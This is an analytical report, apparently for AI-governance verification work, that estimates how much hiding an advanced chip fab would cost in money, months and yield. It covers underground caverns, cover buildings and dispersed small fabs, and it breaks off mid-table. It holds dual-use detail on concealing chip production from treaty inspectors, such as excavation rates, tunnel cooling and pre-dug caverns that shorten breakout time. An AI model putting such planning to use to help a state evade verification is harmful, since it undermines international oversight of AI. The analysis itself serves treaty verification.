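# What hiding a chip fab would cost in money, time and yield

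## What an openly built fab costs and how long it takes

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, is a factory that makes computer chips on thin discs of silicon. Only a few companies run fabs advanced enough to make the chips behind modern artificial intelligence (AI), and each one costs billions of dollars and takes years to build. Because these fabs are scarce, they interest people who want governments to have some control over AI. Khan (2021) argued in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* that the United States and its allies could influence how AI develops by controlling the production of advanced chips, and some proposals for an international AI treaty rest on a similar idea.

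Developers train the leading AI models on large numbers of chips. Grunewald and Phenicie (2023), in *Introduction to AI chip making in China*, put the number for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model that year, at about 25,000 and noted that the typical number was rising. A treaty could therefore hold back AI development by capping the number of chips a state owns. But the cap would do little if the state could secretly make more, so the treaty would also have to cover fabs, and its inspectors would have to allow for fabs they didn't know about.

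A treaty violator's *breakout time*, a term from nuclear arms control, is how long it needs after deciding to cheat to have a stated amount of undeclared computing power. Analysts often measure that power in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. A fab hidden underground, behind a cover business or across several small sites would presumably cost more, start later and waste more silicon than the same fab built openly. The *concealment penalty* is this extra cost, delay and waste. No published study seems to measure it directly, so any estimate has to start with the *open fab*, the same plant without concealment, for which there are decent figures.

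### From silicon wafer to working chip

A fab starts with a wafer, a polished silicon disc, 300 millimetres (12 inches) across in modern plants. According to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the wafer goes through hundreds of process steps on dozens of kinds of machine. The steps repeat in a loop, layer by layer, until the wafer holds a grid of finished circuits. A deposition tool lays a thin film on the wafer. A lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate to print the pattern in a light-sensitive coating, and an etching tool cuts the pattern into the film. In some rounds, an ion implanter also fires charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts. Cleaning and measuring tools work between the steps.

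Each rectangle in the grid is a *die*. Workers at a packaging plant cut the dies apart, test them and mount the good ones. In an H100, the processor die sits beside stacks of memory chips. The share of dies that work is the *yield*, and the average number of flaws per square centimetre that would ruin a chip is the *defect density*. At a given defect density, a larger die is more likely to contain such a flaw, which tends to lower the yield of AI processors because they are among the largest dies made.

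Fabs differ by *node*, the generation of their process. Names like "7 nm" once referred to a physical dimension, but Grunewald and Phenicie suggest reading them like 4G and 5G. A smaller number means more transistors in the same area. The node depends heavily on lithography. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print most layers of any modern chip. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print finer patterns in fewer passes, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them.

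The building has to keep this machinery clean, still and supplied. In a 2025 talk covered by Semiconductor Digest, Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, an engineering firm that has worked on close to 300 fabs, described a large modern plant with 40,000 square metres of cleanroom and some 2,000 tools, each with about 50 connections for utilities and process materials. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites estimates that a fab uses about five million gallons of water a day and that a leading-edge fab uses as much electricity in a year as 50,000 homes.

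He also listed land with little seismic activity among a fab's needs. This isn't a strict requirement, since Taiwan and Japan, two of the main chipmaking countries, both have frequent earthquakes, but shaking does affect the tools. When a magnitude 7 earthquake struck Kumamoto in southern Japan on 28 July 2026, the local fab of TSMC, a Taiwanese company and the world's largest contract chipmaker, had its utilities running normally by the next day. Its engineers still had to inspect and recalibrate the equipment, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC*. Chiang (2026), in *Kumamoto semiconductor production recovers, TSMC's Japan subsidiary returns to normal operations*, reported that the plant was back to normal by 4 August.

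### What a fab costs

Tools make up 70 to 80% of the capital cost of an advanced fab, according to *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire's 2025 testimony to a US House subcommittee. IAPS gives the same share for a plant costing $10 to 20 billion, with single machines priced from $5 to 10 million up to nearly $400 million for an EUV system. The two figures may not be independent, because McGuire took his from an essay by Brian Potter and the IAPS number could easily have the same origin. Blaschitz is a better check because he started from the cost of the building. He put a large new fab above $20 billion, including $4 to 6 billion for the facility, which leaves roughly 70 to 80% for tools. VerWey gives a wider range for the building, at 20 to 40%.

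A fab's cost is hard to interpret without its size and node. Size is usually measured in *wafer starts*, the number of wafers a plant begins to process each month. TSMC's projects in Arizona and Kumamoto offer four usable pairs of cost and capacity. TSMC (2020) announced its first Arizona fab as a $12 billion project. TSMC's *DENSO to Take Minority Stake in JASM* (2022) gives the capacity of the first fab in Kumamoto, where JASM is the local subsidiary. When that fab opened, TSMC put the whole site at more than $20 billion for over 100,000 wafers a month across two fabs. The second fab's budget was $12.2 billion until TSMC moved it to 3 nm in February 2026 and raised the figure to $17 billion, according to The Japan News' *TMSC to Produce 3-Nanometer Semiconductors in Kumamoto Pref* (2026). Evertiq's *TSMC targets 3nm production at second Japan fab by 2028* (2026) gives the fab's new capacity,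 taken from a government filing.

| Plant | Node | Wafer starts a month | Cost | Cost per 1,000 monthly starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumamoto fab 1 | 12–28 nm | 55,000 | about $8 billion | $0.14 billion |
| Kumamoto fab 2, first plan | mostly 6–12 nm | about 45,000 | $12.2 billion | $0.27 billion |
| Arizona fab 1, plan of 2020 | 5 nm | 20,000 | $12 billion | $0.60 billion |
| Kumamoto fab 2, plan of 2026 | 3 nm | 15,000 | $17 billion | $1.13 billion |

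The last column is calculated from the other figures. Two of those figures, the cost of Kumamoto's first fab and the original capacity of its second, were themselves calculated by subtracting one published figure from another. The 3 nm row combines a budget and a capacity from different reports, and TSMC may intend to add capacity later. Even allowing for large errors, a given number of wafers costs several times as much to produce at 3 nm as at 28 nm.

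### How long construction and ramp-up take

The best data on building time come from VerWey, who used an industry database covering 1990 to 2020. The 635 new-site fabs he studied took an average of 682 days, a little over 22 months, from the start of construction to the start of production. Japan was quickest, averaging 584 days, followed by South Korea (620), Taiwan (654), Europe and the Middle East (690), China (701), the Americas (736) and Southeast Asia (781).

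The average for American fabs rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while China's fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s, when the country started 95 fabs. Size seems to matter little. China's 32 largest projects, those of 100,000 wafer starts a month or more, took 655 days on average, slightly less than Chinese fabs in general. VerWey cautions that foreign companies such as Samsung and TSMC own most of the large advanced plants in China, so they account for some of that speed.

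He counts from the start of construction, which leaves out design and permits. Blaschitz included both, and he gave about 20 months for a very large fab in Taiwan, 34 in Europe and 38 in the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*, citing Exyte, attributes the American figure to slow permits and to building crews that do not work around the clock. According to CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*, a presidential advisory council found in 2017 that permits alone can take 12 to 18 months for a large US fab. Builders' experience also matters. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* reports that the United States had gone more than 20 years without large-scale fab construction, and that few of its builders knew how to do it.

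The shorter timeline is probably the right one for a treaty violator. Its government can waive its own permits, but it still has to design the plant.

After a fab produces its first wafers, it goes through a *ramp-up* to full output, during which engineers add tools, tune the process and reduce defects. There seems to be no dataset like VerWey's for this period, so the evidence comes from individual cases. TSMC's 2 nm process entered volume production in late 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 it still brought in only 8% of wafer revenue, and its ramp-up was the main reason the company's gross margin fell, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). The world's most experienced chipmaker, working in its home country, was therefore still ramping up after nine months or more.

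TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said in The Korea Times' *TSMC expects 'strong, multi-year' demand for AI chips* (2026) that new processes have to start in Taiwan because ramping them up requires researchers and factory staff to work closely together. The company considers moving a process overseas only after it has stabilised.

### Arizona and Kumamoto: new sites with nothing hidden

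A hidden fab would nearly always be a new fab in a new place, so an estimate of what secrecy adds should exclude the problems that any greenfield project has. TSMC's overseas plants are a fair control because they involve one company working in unfamiliar places with every incentive to be open.

TSMC's Arizona fabs fell behind schedule. In 2020 the company planned to start building in 2021 and start production in 2024. Fortune (2024) reports that it then delayed full production at the first fab to 2025, and the second fab from 2026 to 2027 or 2028, after it failed to find enough skilled staff to install equipment and ran into disputes over safety and management. C.C. Wei, the chief executive, complained that every step needed a permit and that permits took at least twice as long as in Taiwan. The company drew up 18,000 rules to work out the regulations, at a cost of $35 million, according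 to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Arizona*.

The first fab's final delay looks smaller than the headlines suggested. Mass production began in the fourth quarter of 2024, just about meeting the year TSMC first announced, although full output came later. TSMC then moved the second fab up from 2028 to the second half of 2027 under pressure from American customers, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). By 15 October 2026 the building was complete and tools were going in, with volume production due in the third quarter of 2027, according to UDN's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*. That allows roughly nine to eleven months between tool installation and volume output.

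TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto went more smoothly. Construction began in April 2022, and mass production started on schedule at the end of 2024, about 32 months later. The second fab has slipped from the end of 2027 to 2028, but TSMC changed its node in the meantime. The first fab was easier in one respect, since it runs processes of 12 nm and older. Still, its record suggests that much of Arizona's trouble came from American conditions, and that building in a new place is a smaller problem by itself.

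Planned spending in Arizona has grown from $12 billion to $265 billion, and in December 2026 Wei announced another $100 billion, which formal statements did not yet include, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026). Most of the growth comes from a bigger plan, with a dozen fabs and packaging plants in place of one fab, so the total is a poor guide to what one fab costs. Comparing the cost of building the same thing in Taiwan and the United States is more useful, but the sources disagree widely. Blaschitz said that construction costs about twice as much in the United States as in Taiwan, while tools cost about the same. Huang put American fab construction at four to five times the Taiwanese cost in an interview that appears in TrendForce's *TSMC’s $265B U.S. Bet* (2026).

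Suppose a fab would cost 100 in Taiwan, with 75 for tools and 25 for the building. At Blaschitz's ratio, the building would cost 50 and the whole fab 125. At Huang's, the building would cost 100 to 125 and the whole fab 175 to 200, assuming Huang meant the building alone, which seems likely but is not certain. So in a country with expensive labour and slow permits, a fab built openly on a new site can cost from a quarter more to twice as much as in Taiwan. A state building at home with its own experienced crews should pay much less of this extra cost.

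Running costs also rise, though by less. Before the first Arizona fab opened, TechPowerUp's *TSMC Arizona Plant Operations Will Reportedly Cost 30% More Than Taiwan Sites* put the difference at 30%, mainly because of tariffs and the cost of shipping materials from Taiwan. In October 2026 TSMC estimated that its overseas fabs would take nearly 2 percentage points off the whole company's gross margin that year and 3 to 4 points in later years, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看* (2026). The Arizona subsidiary still made a profit of about $514 million in 2025, its first full year, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Arizona project proceeds well but faces water, labor challenges* (2026). The Kumamoto fab made its first profit in the first quarter of 2026, which Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Kumamoto unit fab swings to profit in Q1* (2026) links to fuller use of the plant. Profit depends on customers,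 so it is a poor guide to how quickly the machinery began running reliably.

The control is most informative on yield, because the penalty there is close to zero. In October 2024 the head of TSMC Arizona said that early yields were about four percentage points above those of comparable Taiwanese fabs. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) gives two reasons why this comparison favours Arizona. The 4 nm process had already run in Taiwan for more than two years, and the first Arizona products were mostly small dies of around 100 square millimetres, while the Nvidia processors then running in Tainan were nearly 800. By July 2026 Huang was describing Arizona's yields as "as good as" the flagship fab's, which is a more modest claim and probably a more reliable one.

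TSMC helped achieve that result by transferring a finished process and bringing construction partners over from Taiwan. It had prepared less for WaferTech, the fab it founded in Washington State in 1996, which took four years to run normally and whose profit margins on identical products stayed 20 to 25% below Taiwan's. The Arizona fab also depends on outside suppliers. Patel and colleagues describe an outage at Linde, which runs the site's gas plant, that sent impure gas into the fab and forced TSMC to scrap wafers worth millions of dollars.

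### The reference fab

The worked examples apply the penalties of concealment to one reference fab, an invented plant built openly. All its numbers are assumptions. The right-hand column gives the nearest published figures for comparison.

| Feature | Reference fab | Nearest published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 10,000 wafer starts a month | Arizona fab 1: 10,000 at opening, 20,000 planned |
| Node | 7 nm class | China's leading foundry, SMIC: volume production in 2023 |
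| Cost | index of 100: 75 for tools, 25 for building and utilities | tools 70–80% |
| Time to first wafers | 24 months | 22 months on average worldwide; 20 in Taiwan and 38 in the US with permits and design |
| Ramp-up | 12 months, rising in a straight line | TSMC's 2 nm: still ramping after nine months or more |
| Dies | 90 per wafer, 6 square centimetres each | Nvidia's largest: about 8 square centimetres |
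| Defect density | 0.1 per square centimetre | none; assumes a mature process |

The node is 7 nm because a state under export controls could plausibly run it. SMIC reached 7 nm without EUV machines, whose sale to China the Dutch government had blocked since 2019. The die count follows from the wafer's geometry, since a 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 118 dies of this size by area, but roughly 28 of them are lost at the round edge.

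The cost index is deliberately not in dollars, but it can be roughly converted. A plant with 10,000 wafer starts would cost about $2.7 billion at the rate of Kumamoto's original second fab and about $6 billion at the rate of the 2020 Arizona plan, so one index point is worth between $27 million and $60 million. The low end is probably too low, since a plant this small loses some economies of scale.

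The 24 months look reasonable for a country that builds fabs often but optimistic for one that does not. Subtracting VerWey's average leaves less than two months for design. The ramp-up and the defect density are even more optimistic, because both assume a team that already knows its process. A state starting 7 nm production from scratch would do worse than these figures even if it hid nothing.

During the 12-month ramp-up, the reference fab processes 60,000 wafers, half of what it would process in a year at full capacity. At a defect density of 0.1, a little over half of dies this size work, so the fab makes roughly half a million working dies a month at full capacity. Each month that secrecy delays the plant loses that many working dies.

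## What building underground adds to cost and construction time

An underground fab needs the same machines as an open one. Digging changes only the cost of the building and its utilities, which make up 25 of the 100 points in the reference fab's cost index. If *m* is how many times dearer the building is underground than on the surface, then

total cost index = 100 × (tool share + building share × m) = 75 + 25 × m

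If the building accounts for a quarter of a fab's cost, doubling the cost of the building raises the total by 25%, tripling it by 50% and quadrupling it by 75%. The other three quarters goes on tools, which cost the same wherever the fab is built. The increase depends on the building's share of the total, which published estimates put at 20 to 40%.

| m | Building share 20% | Building share 25% (reference fab) | Building share 40% |
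|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 110 | 112.5 | 120 |
| 2 | 120 | 125 | 140 |
| 3 | 140 | 150 | 180 |
| 4 | 160 | 175 | 220 |

The 40% column roughly describes the United States at Blaschitz's construction costs, so going underground hurts more there than in Taiwan.

The right value of m, the ratio of underground to surface building cost, is uncertain. Besides the walls and roof, the building budget covers the cleanroom, electrical equipment, water plant, and gas and exhaust systems. Most of these cost about the same in a cavern, though they are more awkward to fit in. Suppose the bare structure takes a third of the building budget and everything else costs 25% more underground. Then even if the structure cost four times its surface price, m would only reach about 2.2. For m to reach 4, the structure would have to cost 9.5 times its surface price. These proportions are guesses, but they make an m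 of 4 look pessimistic.

### Estimates from nuclear engineering

The best comparisons of the same plant above and below ground come from nuclear power. In the 1970s American utilities expected to build many reactors, and some engineers thought that putting them in rock would contain accidents better and allow sites closer to cities. Like a fab, a reactor has expensive equipment, a demanding building and a lot of waste heat. But the figures that follow are all estimates for plants that nobody built.

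*Underground nuclear power plant siting*, a 1972 Aerospace Corporation study sponsored jointly with the California Institute of Technology, presented three layouts for a light-water reactor, the most common kind. It estimated the cost of the excavation and cavern linings under different assumptions about geology and earthquakes, and the totals were a small percentage of the cost of a comparable surface plant. A 1975 journal article of the same title, by Watson, Kammer and colleagues, put the added cost at less than 10% in favourable rock. Its design split the plant between several caverns to limit the span of each roof. The article may well draw on the same work, so the two estimates should not be treated as independent.

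*Pros and cons of underground siting* (1981), from the engineering firm Acres American, gives the most pessimistic estimate, that building underground might add about 25% to the capital cost and up to 18 months to the schedule.

With the building at 25% of a fab's cost, a 10% penalty on the whole plant corresponds to an m of 1.4, and a 25% penalty to an m of 2. There are two reasons to think a fab would do worse than a reactor. First, rock can replace the massive containment building that a surface reactor needs, but a fab has no containment building, so it can't make this saving. Myers and Elkins (2009) relied on the saving in *Underground Collocation of Nuclear Power Reactors and Repository* when they argued that a group of underground reactors could be cheaper than the usual kind. Second, a fab suffers more from being split up, because each wafer goes back and forth between the same kinds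 of tool hundreds of times.

Myers and Elkins also explained why the earlier studies had found higher costs. At a conference in 1981, engineers from the United States, Canada, Japan and elsewhere agreed that underground nuclear plants were feasible but more expensive, mainly because of the shafts and tunnels. Myers and Elkins proposed spreading that expense over 10 to 20 reactors at one site, though they described their own work as conceptual and qualitative. A small hidden fab could not do this, because the output of a single plant would have to cover the cost of its access tunnels, ventilation shafts and escape routes.

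Design is another problem. Foundation Sciences, an Oregon consultancy with a stake in selling underground plants, argued in *Underground siting is a nuclear option* (1976) that underground nuclear plants could be economically attractive, but only if engineers designed each one for its site instead of burying a surface design. A chipmaker would usually prefer to bury a surface design, because copying a working fab as closely as possible is a good way to get a process running in a new place. So the state would either excavate enough rock to hold a copy of a surface fab or design a new layout and lose some of the benefit of its experience.

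These estimates were never tested against a real construction budget. California passed a law in 1976 that required a study of underground reactors, and *Conceptual design and estimated cost of nuclear power plants in mined caverns* was one of the reports that followed. The state also considered covering a surface plant with soil instead. A Sandia Laboratories study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, described in *Some Geotechnical And Planning Considerations In Underground Siting Of Nuclear Power Plant* (Lee, Oberth and Taylor, 1979), found that underground plants would contain some accidents better than surface plants. The commission still decided not to require them, and utilities kept building at the surface.

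American reactors of that period often cost far more than their builders had forecast. If overruns would have raised the cost of both kinds of plant by the same proportion, the ratio between them could still be about right. But tunnelling adds a risk of its own, because engineers can't be sure what the rock is like until they reach it. I therefore lean towards the 25% figure.

### What one underground chip plant cost

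At least one company, ESPROS Photonics, has built a chip plant partly inside a mountain, at Sargans in eastern Switzerland, where it makes light sensors for 3D cameras. ESPROS had nothing to hide, so its costs include building in rock but not secrecy.

*Underground Chip Factory*, a project page by Amberg Engineering, which designed the caverns, gives their overall cost as 13 million Swiss francs. The main cavern is 18 metres high, 18 metres wide and 100 metres long, with a smaller one beside it. The page lists 50,000 of excavated material without a unit, presumably cubic metres, since the main cavern alone has a volume of up to 32,400. If so, the caverns cost about 260 francs per cubic metre excavated, or about 400 if the whole cost is divided by the main cavern's volume alone.

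The rest of the plant cost much more. ESPROS Photonics' press release *Sargans gets new microchip plant* (2007) announced a 120 million franc project. Swissmem's *Heureka!* (2023), an issue of the Swiss technology industry's magazine, reports that the founder, Beat De Coi, had expected to need about 160 million and spent about 100 million, including research. The caverns accounted for 13% of that 100 million. Going underground therefore added at most 15% to the cost of everything else, even if an ordinary building would have cost nothing.

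This is the only price here that somebody paid, but the plant is very different from a 7 nm fab. It uses 200-millimetre wafers and a 150 nm process, and according to Hewett's *Made in Switzerland...inside a mountain* (2011), its underground cleanroom covers 2,700 square metres. ESPROS may also have spent less than planned because it built less than planned. Hewett described the cleanroom as class 1, which allows about one dust particle in 28 litres of air. Twelve years later, Swissmem described it as class 100.

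The cost per cubic metre is more useful than the total because it can be scaled up. Blaschitz's large plant has 40,000 square metres of cleanroom and costs more than $20 billion, so a $6 billion plant, the top of the reference fab's range, might have 12,000. Sargans needed about 18 cubic metres of rock excavated per square metre of cleanroom. A modern fab would need more, because it has fans above the cleanroom, pumps below it and large utility halls. Assuming 60 cubic metres per square metre, the total would be 720,000 cubic metres, about 14 times as much as at Sargans.

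At 260 to 400 francs per cubic metre, and treating a franc as a dollar, the excavation would cost $190 million to $290 million, or 12 to 19% of the reference fab's $1.5 billion building budget. The rock could easily be worse than at Sargans, the halls would probably have to be wider, and prices have risen since 2009. Tripling the unit cost to allow for all this gives an m of about 1.4 to 1.6 and a total cost index of 109 to 114.

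The scaled-up Swiss price and the nuclear estimates therefore overlap, with m between 1.4 and 2. They have little in common apart from the subject, so their agreement is mildly reassuring. An m of 2 is a cautious choice for the worked examples and adds $0.7 billion to $1.5 billion to the cost of the reference fab. An m of 3 would suit a state with bad rock or little tunnelling experience, but none of the evidence here supports an m of 4.

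### Whether rock saves money

ESPROS claimed that its mountain site was cheaper than a normal one. Enrico Marchesi, then its head of marketing and sales, told Hewett that there was "simply no way to build and operate this fab at lower cost". He said that solid rock made expensive vibration isolation unnecessary, the air inside stayed at 14°C all year, and the company paid small royalties instead of buying land. The company also sold the excavated rock to the construction industry for a seven-figure sum.

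If this were true in general, an underground fab would have no cost penalty, and an m of 2 would be badly wrong. The vibration argument is the best of the three. Lithography machines blur their patterns if the floor shakes, and according to Swissmem the valley floor around Sargans is soft enough to carry vibrations from trains and lorries. But this compares the mountain with the soft ground next to it, and a fab built on bedrock at the surface would also have a stiff floor. Much of the vibration in a fab also comes from its own pumps and fans, which would move into the mountain with it.

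The possible saving is also small. Even if vibration control took 10% of the building budget, removing it would save 2.5 points on the reference fab's index, while an m of 2 adds 25. The Acres American article lists insulation from heat and vibration among the advantages of going underground, but still estimates that a plant would cost about 25% more.

Earthquakes are a better reason to go underground. Myers and Elkins noted that seismic shaking is usually much weaker deep in bedrock. In a country like Japan, this could spare a fab some stoppages and recalibration like those after the Kumamoto earthquake. The savings would come every few years, but they seem unlikely to cover the cost of excavation.

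The steady 14°C underground matters less as fabs get bigger. Swissmem reports that the cleanroom at Sargans has to stay within a tenth of a degree, and that the planned plant needed as much energy as a village of 2,000 people. In a plant that small, the weather outside significantly affects the energy bill. An advanced fab produces so much heat that it needs cooling in any weather, and rock is a good insulator, so it would hold that heat in. Cheap land hardly matters to a government, and a state with a secret fab could not openly sell the excavated rock.

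The Swiss plant at Sargans is good evidence that a company can build a cleanroom in rock at a moderate price, but it provides very little evidence about whether an advanced process would yield better there. When Marchesi made his claim, an outside foundry was still processing the company's wafers, and he hoped to have the mountain fab fully operational in two years. By 2023, Swissmem was describing the company as making chips partly underground, but Swissmem's photograph of the blasted cavern shows a space that the company uses for tests.

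### Heat, air and water

Everything that enters or leaves an underground fab has to pass through tunnels and shafts, and the largest load is heat. An advanced fab that uses as much electricity as 50,000 homes draws about 60 megawatts on average, assuming each home uses 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, and nearly all of that power turns into heat.

Air is a poor way to remove the heat. If the outgoing air were 10 degrees warmer than the incoming air, the fab would need about 5,000 cubic metres of it every second. Water could carry the same heat at about 1.4 cubic metres a second, so a sensible design would pipe hot water out and release the heat outside. Russia's underground reactors near Zheleznogorsk, in Siberia, drew cooling water from the Yenisei river. Myers and Elkins reported that all three ran successfully for decades, and that the site also had an underground chemical processing plant.

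The fab still needs fresh air to replace what it constantly expels with its fumes. Suppose it needs a million cubic metres an hour, and the tunnels add 1,000 pascals of resistance in each direction. With fans and pumps that are 60% efficient, moving the air would take about 0.9 megawatts and circulating the cooling water another 0.2, which together is around 2% of the fab's electricity. Supplying fresh water is even easier, since a single pipe about half a metre wide could carry five million gallons a day.

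The assumptions could be off by a factor of two or three without making energy a large part of the penalty. Swissmem also describes a small saving, because the air underground has far fewer dust particles than the air outside and the filters have less to remove. Outside air at Sargans normally has at least 1,000 times as many dust particles as the cleanroom allows, and up to 5,000 times as many when the warm Föhn wind blows.

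Safety is likely to cost more than electricity. Chipmaking uses highly toxic gases and acids, and a leak or a fire is much more dangerous in a closed cavern than in a building with doors on every side. Amberg listed ventilation and escape routes among the things that needed detailed planning, even in a small plant. Most of this expense is one-off and belongs in m. But the fab would also need more safety staff and longer stoppages after an alarm, and there seem to be no good figures for either.

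### How many months excavation adds

Underground work is slow mainly because crews have to excavate a cavern before they can install a cleanroom in it, and builders want to keep precision tools away from blasting. They can still order tools, build power lines, prefabricate parts of the cleanroom and train staff during the digging. They can also fit out the first halls while crews finish excavating the last ones, if the two groups don't have to share a tunnel.

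The following schedule splits the reference fab's 24 months into steps and compares them with the steps for the same fab built underground. The split is an assumption, though the ten months for tools fall within the nine to eleven that TSMC allowed at its second Arizona fab. *E* is the number of months of excavation.

| Step | Open fab (months) | Underground fab (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Design and site investigation | 2 | 4 |
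| Foundations and shell | 7 | none |
| Access tunnels | none | 3 |
| Excavation of the halls | none | E |
| Finishing the lining and waterproofing | none | 3 |
| Cleanroom and utilities | 5 | 6 |
| Tools, up to first wafers | 10 | 10 |
| Saved by fitting out the first halls early | none | −4 |
| Total | 24 | 22 + E |

The delay is therefore E − 2 months. A blasting crew that advances four metres a day in a tunnel with a cross-section of 100 square metres removes 400 cubic metres a day, so five crews would remove 2,000. At that rate, 720,000 cubic metres takes 12 months, and the fab starts 10 months late. At 3,000 cubic metres a day the delay is 6 months, and at 1,000 it is 22 months. The Acres American estimate of up to 18 months for a nuclear plant falls inside this range.

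Real projects suggest the fast case is optimistic. At a former gold mine in South Dakota, crews took about three years, ending in early 2024, to remove roughly 800,000 tons of rock for a neutrino experiment, or around 250 cubic metres a day. They worked about 1.5 kilometres down and had to hoist the rock up a shaft. Excavating a fab through road tunnels into a hillside should go much faster, but it would still need many crews working at once.

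Sargans is less useful as evidence on construction time than on cost. ESPROS planned to start construction in November 2007, and Amberg dates the opening to 2009, so the caverns took about two years at most. In August 2011, full operation was still two years away. But ESPROS was funding the plant from sales of its other products, which probably explains more of the delay than building in rock does.

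Iran's uranium enrichment plants are precedents for a state hiding a factory underground. Fordow is inside a mountain near Qom. Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, that construction began in the second half of 2007, although satellite images showed earlier work there. The plant, designed for about 3,000 centrifuges, started enriching uranium in December 2011, at least four years after construction began. At Natanz, builders put two much larger halls in a pit and covered them over, which avoided mining. An Iranian opposition group revealed the site in 2002, and enrichment in the halls began in 2007.

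Neither case isolates the cost of digging. Iran suspended enrichment for part of that time under a deal with European governments, and it also had trouble making its centrifuges work. A useful budget would have to separate the halls from the machines inside them, and Iran has had little reason to publish one. The two sites are weak evidence for any particular value of m, but they do show that a government can finish such a project under pressure and should expect it to take years.

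For the worked examples, 10 months is a reasonable central estimate of the delay, with a range of 6 to 22 months. At half a million working dies a month, the reference fab would lose about five million dies to a 10-month delay, which would probably hurt the violator more than the extra cost.

A state could avoid much of this delay by digging before it decides to cheat. Breakout time starts with that decision, so using a cavern that already exists for another purpose would shorten it by the time needed for excavation and part of the design work. Old mines are less promising. The mountain at Sargans contains about 90 kilometres of tunnels from an iron mine that closed in the 1960s, but ESPROS still blasted a new cavern for its fab.

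## What a cover building or several small sites cost in output

A state that doesn't want to build underground can still avoid putting up one conspicuous new plant. It can fit out an existing factory or warehouse and keep an ordinary business running in part of it, or it can build several small fabs instead of a large one. The cover business mainly takes up floor space, while dispersal mainly requires more tools, because chipmaking machines come in whole units and a small fab can't keep all of them busy. Nobody seems to have measured either penalty for a hidden fab. The nearest evidence comes from open fabs and from German aircraft factories in the Second World War.

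### Fitting a fab into an existing building

An existing building saves the cost of a shell and part of the power and water supply. The building and utilities account for 25 of the 100 points on the reference fab's index. The bare structure is about a third of that, or 8 points, under the assumption used in the underground estimate. If connections to the grid and water mains account for another 2, a suitable building that cost nothing would save 10 points, which corresponds to an m of 0.6 in the underground cost formula.

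As a rough check, McKinsey's *Semiconductors etching the new map of strategic supply* puts construction at 10 to 15% of the levelized cost per wafer (a fab's total spending spread over the wafers it makes) for a 28 nm fab that starts 400,000 wafers a year. Free construction would therefore make each wafer at most 15% cheaper. Utilities account for another 10 to 15%, but that share presumably includes electricity and water bills, which an old building would not reduce. A 7 nm fab would save a smaller share than a 28 nm one because tools make up more of its cost.

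Few existing buildings are suitable for a hidden fab. A modern fab needs several tall storeys because it has fans above the cleanroom and pumps below it. A typical warehouse is one hall on a single concrete slab. The slab can carry heavy loads, but lorries outside and the fab's own pumps would shake it too much for lithography. Builders would have to cut out part of the slab and pour a separate foundation for the tools, and probably dig down or raise the roof as well. A disused chip or display factory would need much less work, but inspectors would probably have a list of those.

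If the alterations cost between 3 and 8 points, the 10-point saving shrinks to between 2 and 7. Buying 42,000 square metres of industrial floor at $1,000 a square metre would use up about one more point. A cover business that employed 200 people at $50,000 each and earned nothing would lose $10 million a year, or one to two points over five years. The total index would then be between 95 and 101. On these guesses, a cover building costs about the same as an open one, whereas a cavern at an m of 2 adds 25 points.

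The schedule looks similar. For the open fab, the table uses the same 24-month breakdown as the underground estimate. The other two columns are assumptions.

| Step | Open fab (months) | Suitable building (months) | Unsuitable building (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and survey | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Foundations and shell | 7 | none | none |
| Stripping out and new floors | none | 2 | 8 |
| Cleanroom and utilities | 5 | 5 | 7 |
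| Tools, up to first wafers | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 24 | 20 | 29 |

A good cover building saves four months, but a bad one adds five. Installing the tools takes ten months either way, so a cover building can't save much time.

The power supply is the part of an existing site that a state could most easily reuse. In *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) wrote that China has multi-gigawatt substations at aluminium mills that it could convert to supply data centres in less than six months. But a data centre is a much simpler building than a fab, so this estimate is little guide to how soon a fab could start up on the same site.

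Lost floor space reduces output more. The reference fab needs up to about 12,000 square metres of cleanroom. If every square metre of cleanroom needs another 2.5 for pumps, water treatment, gas and offices, the whole plant takes 42,000 square metres. A cover business that occupies a third of such a building leaves room for about 6,700 wafer starts a month instead of 10,000, and one that occupies half leaves room for 5,000. The state could find a larger building, but few are much larger than that. Power is also a limit, because an advanced fab can draw tens of megawatts, far more than a warehouse or a furniture factory. An ordinary building would need either a new power supply, which removes one of the savings, or a smaller fab.

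### Why small fabs cost more per wafer

A smaller fab costs more per wafer even when nothing is wrong with the building. The Memory Guy blog post *Why are NAND Flash Fabs so Huge?* explains why with a made-up factory that paints wafers. A sander handles three wafers an hour, a painter two and a dryer seven. The smallest line that keeps every machine busy has 14 sanders, 21 painters and 6 dryers, and it finishes 42 wafers an hour. Any smaller line leaves a machine idle part of the time.

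The same thing happens when a state splits one fab across several sites. At each site,

number of tools of one type = wafer starts at the site ÷ starts that one tool can serve, rounded up

This example uses three types of tool, and all its numbers except the scanner's price are invented. A lithography scanner costs $50 million, the price The Memory Guy gives for the most expensive DUV type, and can serve 2,000 wafer starts a month. An etcher costs $5 million and serves 400, and an inspection tool costs $20 million and serves 6,000. The table shows what it costs to start 10,000 wafers a month.

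| Layout | Scanners | Etchers | Inspection tools | Cost | Cost with one spare of each type at every site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 5 | 25 | 2 | $415 million | $490 million |
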